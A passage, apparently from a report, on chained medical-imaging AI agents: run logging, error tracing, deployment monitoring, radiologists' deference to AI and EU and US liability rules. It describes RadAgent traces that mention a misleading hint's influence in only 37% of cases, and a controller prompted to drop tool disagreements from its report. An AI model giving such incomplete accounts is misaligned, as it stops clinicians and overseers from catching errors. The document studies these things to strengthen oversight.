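In the X-ray test, the agent escalated 84% of the less certain half of the findings when it had the risk flag, up from 66% when it had the numbers. It therefore escalated at least 42% of all findings with the flag. Confident mistakes fell from 8.5% to 2.7% of the less certain half, partly because the agent accepted fewer predictions. The error rate among the predictions it accepted fell proportionally less, from about 25% to 17%.

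*Policy-Driven CT-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that can request another phase of a CT examination when repeated outlines of an organ or lesion disagree. The extra scan may resolve the disagreement without a radiologist's second reading, but it exposes the patient to more radiation.

The radiologist's workload depends heavily on false alarms. In the worked example, reviewing the reports flagged out of 10,000 would take about 300 hours at ten minutes each, and almost half of that time would be spent on correct reports. Tools that made fewer errors would not reduce the workload proportionally. If only 2% of the reports were wrong, the same check would still flag 11.2% of all reports, and seven out of eight flagged reports would be correct.

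## Run logs, monitoring and human review

In the worked example with one check, about 400 wrong reports in every 10,000 still get through. When the hospital discovers one, it has to find out which step failed and whether the same fault has affected other patients. To do this, it needs a run log, the stored record of every call, input, return and version in one run of the chain. It may also have a legal duty to keep one.

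### What a run log has to contain

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a common format for logging the use of medical AI. Each time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the person or program that called it, the patient, the inputs, internal artefacts such as retrieved text and confidence scores, the outputs that people receive, the outcome, and feedback from users. Records from the same chain of calls can share an identifier, and each can point to the record of the call that triggered it, so an engineer can reconstruct the chain. The software writes the first part of a record when the call starts, so a tool that crashes still leaves a partial record.

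MedLog makes the internal artefacts optional, but the log for a chain of expert models should include them, because many of the chain's errors start in intermediate outputs. Images take up the most space. The original scan stays in the hospital's archive, so the log needs only its identifier, but the denoised scan may exist only while the agent runs. A denoised scan with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, takes up about 157 MB before compression. Instead of storing it, the hospital could rerun the denoiser when it needs the image, but only if the denoiser always gives the same output for the same scan and the hospital has kept the exact version it used.

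The log also has to include results that the agent didn't use. The software in *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* records every action of an imaging agent, with its arguments, the state of the image viewer and any files it produced. In one lung case, a segmentation model outlined a lesion almost correctly, but the agent discarded the outline. The agent later prompted a new segmentation with a point in the wrong spot, and the result seemed to confirm the mistake. If the log had left out the discarded outline, an engineer would probably have blamed the segmentation model. In another case, the agent requested an alignment calculated from one type of MRI image, but the software applied one calculated from another type. The log therefore has to include both the request and the operation that ran.

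The following invented log is for the false nodule in the chest CT example, which is really a blood vessel.

| Entry | Step and version | Input | Return | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import from scanner | – | Scan A | 2, 4 |
| 2 | Denoiser 2.2, installed the day before | Scan A | Scan B | 3, 7 |
| 3 | Nodule detector 5.0 | Scan B | Solid nodule, 8 mm, right upper lobe, score 0.86 | 5, 6 |
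| 4 | Nodule detector 5.0 | Scan A | No nodule, score 0.21 | Discarded |
| 5 | Guideline search, November library | "Follow-up of 8 mm solid nodule" | Two passages | 6 |
| 6 | Controller | Entries 3 and 5 | Draft report | 7 |
| 7 | Radiologist | Draft report, scan B | Approved after 40 seconds | – |

Suppose a later scan shows that there was never a nodule. Comparing the report with the log, as Dx-Rx does, doesn't reveal the error, because the two agree. The engineer instead works backwards from the false sentence. The guideline passages support the follow-up advice, so the search results matched the controller's query. At the detector's coordinates, scan B shows a round spot but scan A shows a vessel, so the denoiser produced the first wrong output.

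The engineer can then replay the run with denoiser 2.1. If the nodule disappears, the update is the likely cause, and the hospital can search its logs for other patients whose scans went through version 2.2. The log also shows two missed chances to catch the error. The controller discarded entry 4, and the radiologist approved the report without opening scan A.

### How well errors can be traced

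In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured where errors begin in a chain of three language models. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor received that answer and then answered the question again, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions.

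A fixed rule attributed each wrong final answer to the critic, the executor or the planner. The critic was at fault if the executor had been right, and the executor was at fault if it had replaced the planner's right answer with a wrong one. In every other case, the planner was at fault.

Barrak concludes that the vast majority of lasting failures began with the planner but doesn't give a percentage. We can estimate one from the published rates for AGIEval, a set of exam questions. In 2,104 runs, the planners gave 377 wrong answers, and 228 final answers were wrong. The critic introduced 19 of these and the executor at most 11, so 87 to 92% of the wrong final answers began with the planner. The later models corrected at least 149 of the planner's errors.

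The planner's large share partly follows from the design. The planner is the only model that starts from scratch, and a question that each of the three models would get wrong on its own counts against the planner. In the chest CT chain, each expert model contributes information that the earlier ones didn't have, so the first step's share could be much smaller.

Barrak also compared this chain with a simple one, in which each model received the question and the current answer and returned one letter. Structured roles and a fixed hand-off format raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points on AGIEval and 17.3 on PythonIO, a set of programming questions. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the gain was at most 3.8 points. Accuracy fell slightly in 5 of the 24 comparisons.

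Most of the gain on PythonIO can't have come from the hand-offs. Claude answered 53.5% of these questions correctly on its own and 96.1% as the planner, before any other model had contributed. The prompt or the answer format probably caused the difference. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the slower ones took 20 to 25 seconds per question.

Barrak's rule needs the correct answer to every question. Automatic failure attribution is meant to work without those answers. A language model reads the record of a failed run and names the earliest step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of general-purpose agents. Short runs averaged 9 steps and long runs averaged 29.

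| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |

The percentages are consistent with only 63 short and 28 long runs, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that one is better. All of them did far better than random guessing, which would find the right step about 11% of the time in a 9-step run and 3% in a 29-step run. An engineer could use their answers to decide where to look first, but they aren't accurate enough to settle who is to blame.

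Small models seem to contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified the step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, while a simple classifier trained on its internal activations found it in 47.6%. It is unclear whether this applies to the larger commercial models, because the researchers could not examine their activations.

A better record also makes failures easier to locate. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives rules that a run should satisfy, tests every step against them and gives the language model a log of the violations with the evidence for each. On 170 failed runs, this method was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating the critical step. In the chest CT log, a rule that the detector's results on both scans must agree would flag entry 4. Without such a rule, the log would show no violation.

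### Monitoring the chain after deployment

A hospital that monitors only an agent's answers may have to wait months for the true diagnosis to check them against. It would also miss cases where the answer was right but a step had failed. In MedFlowBench, agents had to answer questions about a complete scan and submit evidence, such as a tumour's coordinates. On lung PET/CT scans, GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 for its answers alone but 0.03 when an answer counted only if the evidence was also correct. On brain MRI, where tumours are easier to find, its score fell from 0.71 to 0.66. The lung questions covered matters such as tumour type and stage, which an agent can sometimes guess without finding the tumour.

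A controller can also stop using a tool's results while its final answers remain plausible. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* tests for this in a system that should answer questions from retrieved text, by swapping the supporting passage for one that implies the opposite answer. If the system's answer doesn't change, it isn't using the passage. A hospital could do the same with copies of old runs, replacing "nodule" with "no nodule" in the detector's output and comparing the new reports with the originals.

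**Sampling intermediate outputs.** In a Bern intensive care unit, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to monitor BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure. Even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last blood test was less than 2 hours old but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it predicted lower risk when there was no recent test. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded time points with missing measurements.

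Rarer failures require larger samples to detect. If the denoiser damages 1% of scans, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one damaged scan, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If it damages 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 scans for the same chance. MedLog therefore also allows the software to keep a full trace when a case appears risky, or for every case after a major update.

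**Watching for changed inputs.** *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing versions, settings and doses varied widely among 498 machines in the UK, and that software versions also changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on AI, but *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* suggests that such differences affect performance. In that paper, using separate thresholds for three types of device meant that an AI model flagged almost a third fewer mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran on live data at 12 sites of the UK's National Health Service, the data had shifted enough that the system's threshold needed recalibrating.

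In a chain, the hospital has to monitor what each model receives, because a new denoiser changes the detector's input even if the scanner stays the same. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, recommend comparing the live inputs P with the test inputs Q by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If 10% of the test scans used a sharp reconstruction filter but 50% of the live ones do, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(5) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51. A high value means the old test results may no longer apply, but it doesn't mean the detector has become worse.

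An update can improve a model on average and still make it worse for some patients. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of a commercial mammography model on the same 117,709 examinations. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642 with the older one, but 11 cancers lost that score. Among 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, the number with the highest score went from 90 to 89, although 23 cancers gained that score and 24 lost it. A hospital should therefore compare versions case by case, especially if a score triggers the next step in a chain.

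To decide which later steps to retest, Nilayam and Nayak measure how strongly changes spread. If dᵢ is the change in the output of step i and dⱼ the resulting change in the output of step j, the sensitivity is

σᵢⱼ = E[dⱼ / dᵢ]

Multiplying the sensitivities along a path estimates how much a change in the first step affects the last. If the sensitivity is 0.5 from the denoiser to the detector and 3 from the detector to the report, a change in the denoised scan is 1.5 times as large when it reaches the report, so the hospital should retest the report as well.

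Average sensitivity can mislead because it hides how much individual changes vary. In one business system, some connections had an average close to 1, even though most changes shrank, 12 to 23% grew by more than half, and a few grew about sevenfold. A detector's yes-or-no threshold could have the same effect, since most small changes to the scan don't change the label but a few reverse it.

### Whether an inspectable trace helps clinicians

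Developers often argue that clinicians can catch an agent's errors by inspecting its steps. The chest CT agent in *RadAgent* starts with a draft report from CT-Chat, a model that processes the whole scan. A controller trained with GRPO then works through a checklist of nine areas, calls other tools to check the draft and keeps a running list of findings. This raised the average F1 score over 18 findings by 5.8 percentage points, from about 16% to 22%.

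The team also tested how the agent responded to misleading hints. They added a true or false hint to the prompt for each of 1,000 scans, such as a user's opinion that the scan shows calcified arteries. The tools made the agent harder to mislead. With false hints, RadAgent kept 83.7% of its originally correct answers, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat.

The trace was less useful for explaining why an answer had changed. When a hint changed RadAgent's answer, the trace or report mentioned the hint's influence in only 37.0% of cases. The team treats this figure as an upper limit because the language model that labelled the traces made some mistakes. CT-Chat never mentioned the hint, but it produces only a report.

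RadAgent's prompt can also hide disagreements between tools. Under the prompt, the controller must remove contradictions from the list of findings and follow the majority of the tools, and the final report doesn't have to mention the contradictions. A radiologist would have to open the individual tool outputs to discover that two detectors had disagreed. The team did not test whether radiologists catch more errors when they have the trace.

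### How radiologists respond to wrong suggestions

Studies of simpler AI assistance suggest that many people who read medical scans defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test of nine readers on brain scans, some with a false AI finding.

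| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | False AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped readers in both studies, but it fully protected them only in the brain study. Each percentage in that study comes from just 30 ratings. The mammography experiment probably overstates the problem in practice, because its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

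Readers can also recognise a finding correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding how to manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that trainee radiologists in a simulation changed the patient's management to match a wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study by Song and colleagues, in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with suggestions from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones, with an odds ratio of 1.71, which would raise an acceptance rate of 40%, for example, to 53%. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong cancer diagnosis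 with a persuasive rationale. Greater expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists were each given 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of cases with these explanations, about as often as with little or no explanation (25.0 to 30.6%). When GPT-4 instead listed five possible diagnoses with short reasons, they followed a wrong first choice in 63.3 to 80.0% of cases.

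The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 was wrong in 4 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 7 for the first diagnosis on the list. When the team included only cases that all three formats got right or all three got wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

The two studies are compatible if explanations help when they expose a flaw and mislead when they hide it. A trace of the false nodule could easily mislead because its steps follow logically from one another, the detector's score is high and the guidelines are genuine. The software should display the original scan and the discarded detector result next to the finding, since they contain the useful evidence.

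### What review gains and costs

The benefit of review depends heavily on how often radiologists accept wrong reports. In the worked example with one check, they would review 1,804 of 10,000 reports, including 938 wrong ones, and spend about 300 hours at ten minutes each. The table applies the lowest and highest acceptance rates for GPT-4's explained errors, rounded to 30% and 80%. It assumes that radiologists never introduce errors into correct reports.

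| | Accept 30% of wrong reports | Accept 80% of wrong reports |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 657 | 188 |
| Review time per corrected error | 27 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Reports still wrong, out of 10,000 | 683 | 1,152 |

Without review, 1,340 reports would be wrong. The same 300 hours of review could halve that number or reduce it by only about a seventh.

Reading whole logs would take even longer. Noori and colleagues logged a language model as it extracted sepsis data from patient records in San Diego, and the median was 63 log entries per patient. At ten seconds each, these would take more than ten minutes to read. Most radiologists will need a short display of the decisive images and disagreements, with the full log available for investigations.

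A hospital can sometimes reduce human reading of scans without losing accuracy. In a simulation with the Google mammography system, replacing the second of two human readers with AI cut reading time by 32% and increased cancer detection by 17.7%. But the simulation tested a single model on 115,973 mammograms with long follow-up, and a human still read every case. A chain whose tools change every few months rarely has comparable evidence.

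To limit deference, a hospital could ask radiologists to record their own reading before they see the agent's. This may reduce the benefit of correct advice, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy mainly when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis. As a compromise, the hospital could require an independent first reading only when a finding depends on the denoising or the tools disagree about it.

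## Who is responsible for a wrong result

Suppose the hospital searches its logs for other scans that denoiser 2.2 processed and finds a more harmful error than the false nodule. The denoiser had smoothed away one patient's real 7 mm nodule. The detector found no nodule in the denoised scan but found one in the original with a score of 0.71. The controller discarded that result and wrote "no nodules", and a radiologist approved the report after viewing only the denoised scan. A year later, the patient has lung cancer that has spread.

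Several parties contributed to this error. One of them is the integrator, the firm or hospital that joined the models into a chain.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser's maker | That version 2.2 erases some small nodules, if it had tested for this | The release of the update without a warning |
| Detector's maker | How well the detector works on denoised scans, if it had tested any | Use on untested images, by stating the detector's limits |
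| Language model's maker | That its model sometimes misuses tool returns | Little in this case, beyond disclosing the weakness |
| Integrator | The order of the tools, the date of the update and the conflict between the two detector results | Use of the update before a test of the whole chain, and a display that hid the conflict |
| Radiologist | That the image on the screen was a denoised one, if the software labelled it | Approval of the report without a look at the original scan |

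It is hardest to judge what the radiologist could have known. Granstedt and colleagues point out that a reader can easily recognise a conventional artefact, such as a streak, and trace it to the scanner, but a false structure from a learned model may be impossible to identify without a reference image. They warn that an AI device could lead to worse outcomes even if it makes fewer harmful errors, because clinicians would miss the plausible ones. A missing nodule may be just as hard to notice, since the denoised scan would look like a normal lung. The original scan might have revealed it, and the detector's score of 0.71 suggests there was something to see.

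### Why approved parts can make an unsafe chain

Suppose regulators had rightly approved both the denoiser and the detector. The denoiser's maker had shown that radiologists rate its images at least as highly as the originals. The detector's maker had shown that in ordinary scans it finds 780 of 800 clear nodules and 120 of 200 faint ones, or 900 of 1,000 in total. Neither maker had tested the detector on the denoiser's images. If denoising halves the number of faint nodules the detector finds, from 120 to 60, the chain misses 160 nodules instead of 100, although everything in both applications was true.

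The chain can also change what a model is used for. A regulator may have approved the detector as an aid for radiologists who read the original scan themselves. In the chain, its result determines what the draft report contains, so a missed finding has worse consequences. The controller may have no medical approval, because its maker sells it as a general-purpose language model.

A log of successful calls to approved tools doesn't establish who is responsible for a wrong result either. Ye and colleagues note that a successful call does not show that the agent chose the right tool or interpreted the output correctly.

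Approving the whole chain would be better, but an agent doesn't always run the same chain. With 24 tools, as in the brain MRI agent, there are nearly eight million possible sequences of five calls, which is too many to test. A regulator could instead approve a limited set of sequences and, when a tool is updated, require new tests of every sequence that contains it.

### Duties in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis. If a manufacturer intends a device for use with other devices, the whole combination must be safe, even if each part is already approved. If a combination doesn't fit the devices' original purposes, the firm selling it must have it assessed as a device in its own right. A hospital that builds a device only for its own patients can avoid this assessment under certain conditions, but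 the device must still meet the general safety requirements.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that these systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that needs an assessment by an outside body. Diagnostic software such as a nodule detector normally needs this assessment. Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026.

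| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product rules can replace some of the AI Act's duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

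Other systems on the market before the start date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The makers of a chain whose tools change every few months would struggle to rely on this exception for long.

Medical devices might also be exempted from the AI Act's high-risk requirements before those take effect. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would do this, while allowing the Commission to add specific rules later. The omnibus did not make this change, and Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that the Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. The proposal is still being negotiated as part of a wider revision of device law, and according to the Council of the European Union, Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027.

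The provider, who may not be the original developer, carries most of the duties for a high-risk system. Under the AI Act's supply-chain rules (European Commission, *Article 25*), anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, even if the system is general-purpose. A hospital that uses an ordinary language model to control a diagnostic chain would probably meet this condition. But the chain may not count as high-risk if the hospital builds it only for its own patients and needs no outside assessment.

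The original developer then has to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In the scenario, such a term in the language model's terms of use could leave the hospital without the information it most needs about the controller.

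The provider must also agree in writing with its suppliers what information, access and help they will give it. This covers the makers of the denoiser and the detector, but not people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. The Act doesn't specifically require a supplier to announce updates or share its results on small nodules, so the integrator would have to put these requirements in the contract.

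**Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. A display that hides a conflict between two detector results would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

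The hospital has its own duties as the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also has to monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk. If the hospital expects radiologists to approve each report in 40 seconds, they probably lack the necessary support.

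The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The deployer has to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the scenario, the cancer appears after a year, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months could already have deleted the evidence. For a system that looks for early cancer, an appropriate period would have to be several years.

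A complete technical log may still not show who was supposed to do what. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures result from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight, and that a record of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not capture these causes. The hospital's log could show that the radiologist never opened the original scan, but not whether anyone had told the radiologist to open it.

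EU texts have begun to mention agents. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft extends the high-risk category to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. On this reading, a developer could not avoid the category by splitting a diagnosis into harmless-looking steps. The omnibus also lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies for which an assessment body can seek authorisation. MLex reported in *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) that the Commission also planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain.

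### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't settle who compensates a harmed patient. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that enter the market or service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the new rules, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

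The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missed nodule alone doesn't prove a defect, because no detector finds every nodule.

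If a court finds the chain defective, the directive would apply to each party as follows.

**The integrator** is the manufacturer of the whole chain and is liable even if the defect came from a component it integrated. The integrator can be a hospital that developed the chain for its own use. However, the directive covers such a chain only if its first use was part of a commercial activity, and it is unclear whether a public hospital that treats patients free of charge meets this condition.

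**The denoiser's maker** is liable if its component was defective and made the chain defective. It can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only with a later update if it controlled the update. But it has a defence if the defect in the chain came from the integrator's design. It could argue that it made the denoiser for human readers, and that the integrator chose to rely on the detector's result for the denoised scan alone. The patient could reply that courts have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the denoiser, and that nodule detectors are an obvious example.

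The detector's maker could use the same defence with a better chance of success, because the detector worked correctly on the original scan and the controller did not use the result.

The language model's maker may be liable if the model counts as a component of the product. The directive's definition of a component includes digital services without which a product can't perform one of its functions, so a model that the hospital rents over the internet may qualify. The patient would have to show that the model itself was defective, not just unsuitable for this job.

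The directive doesn't cover careless treatment by the radiologist, so national negligence law applies. The radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturers owe the patient.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can demand the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the others. A small software firm can have the integrator waive this right by contract, but no contract can limit the patient's claim.

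The directive also makes it easier to prove a case about complex technology. If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to disprove the defect or link. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company still has, so it is unclear what would happen if the hospital had deleted the log after six months.

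None of these rules has been tested on a chain of tool calls. As of early December 2026, no court can have applied the new directive to a product it covers, and the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices will not apply for more than a year and a half.

### The FDA's position in the US

US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the conditions, one of which is that the software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. The denoiser and the detector fail this condition, and so does a product that contains them.

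A guideline search on its own might qualify if it also meets the condition described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on it. In the scenario, a radiologist who receives only a guideline passage and the sentence "no nodules" can't review the basis of that sentence, because the evidence is in the two scans.

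The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised in January 2026. Under the revision, the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The condition about images still applies.

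The guidance contains no special rule for agents. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in the field. How the guidance applies therefore depends on what the software is intended to do, whether or not a language model decides the order of the steps.

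Under US law, when a product combines exempt functions with regulated ones, the FDA can assess how the exempt part affects the regulated part. If a company submits a guideline search and a detector as one product, the FDA could therefore examine whether the search distorts how the detector's result is used. This rule doesn't settle who has to test the combination when a hospital connects separately authorised products itself.

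Under the other provision, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Version 2.2 of the denoiser could have passed every test in such a plan and still erased the nodule, because the plan would cover the denoiser but not necessarily the detectors that hospitals connect to it.

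### Who should answer for the error

The law leaves room for disagreement about who ought to bear responsibility. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in the 1990s. In the chest CT chain, each maker can truthfully say that its product worked as promised, even though the patient's cancer went undetected.

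**The clinician.** Ye and colleagues want clinicians to be able to examine, challenge and override an AI system's conclusions, and to keep ultimate authority and responsibility for clinical decisions. This view is reasonable because the radiologist has a direct duty to the patient, may know the patient's history and is the last person who can stop a wrong report. A signature would also mean little if the person who signed could blame the software. If the radiologist knew that the image was denoised and could open the original with one click, it is fair to ask why they didn't open it.

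The argument is weaker if the software hid the original scan and the detector's conflicting result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The radiologist in the scenario did not choose the denoiser, install the update or design the display. Blaming the radiologist alone would also leave version 2.2 in place for the next patient.

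The argument for holding the integrator responsible is that no other party could have tested the denoiser and the detector together, delayed the update or required the software to display conflicting results. The integrator can also refuse suppliers that don't disclose their products' weaknesses. If it has to pay for errors, it has a reason to do all this before a patient is harmed. This position fits the scenario best because the integrator made two of the decisive mistakes, the untested update and the hidden conflict.

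Still, an integrator can act only on what it knows. If the denoiser's maker had found that version 2.2 erases small nodules and kept this secret, the maker would deserve much of the blame. A hospital may also lack the staff and labelled scans to test every combination. If it bore full responsibility, it could give up a tool that helps most patients, or it could buy a finished chain from a large company, which would at least put the duty on a party with more resources.

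**Shared or strict liability.** The patient has no access to the log and can't be expected to find out which of several companies made the decisive mistake. Strict liability with a right to recover the full amount from any liable company solves this problem. Nissenbaum likewise argued for strict liability for some kinds of defective software. Suppose the damages are €300,000 and a court finds both the integrator and the denoiser's maker liable. The patient can collect the whole sum from the integrator, and the two companies can then use the log to argue about their shares. If the denoiser's maker is bankrupt, the integrator bears the loss instead of the patient.

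However, a company can pay compensation without taking responsibility. If every company insures itself and treats the payments as a cost of business, the fault might never be corrected. Thompson rejected the idea that a group's shared responsibility excuses its members, and argued for judging individuals by what they contributed. In the scenario, this would mean asking who approved the update without testing it, who designed the display and who allowed 40 seconds for each report.

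Strict liability also doesn't cover every injury. If the denoiser and the detector were as safe as people are entitled to expect and the nodule was too faint to find, there may be no defect and no negligence. The patient would then receive nothing under either set of rules. When no company can be held liable, the new directive allows member states to compensate patients through national schemes for particular sectors, preferably without public money, but it provides for this only if a defective product caused the damage.
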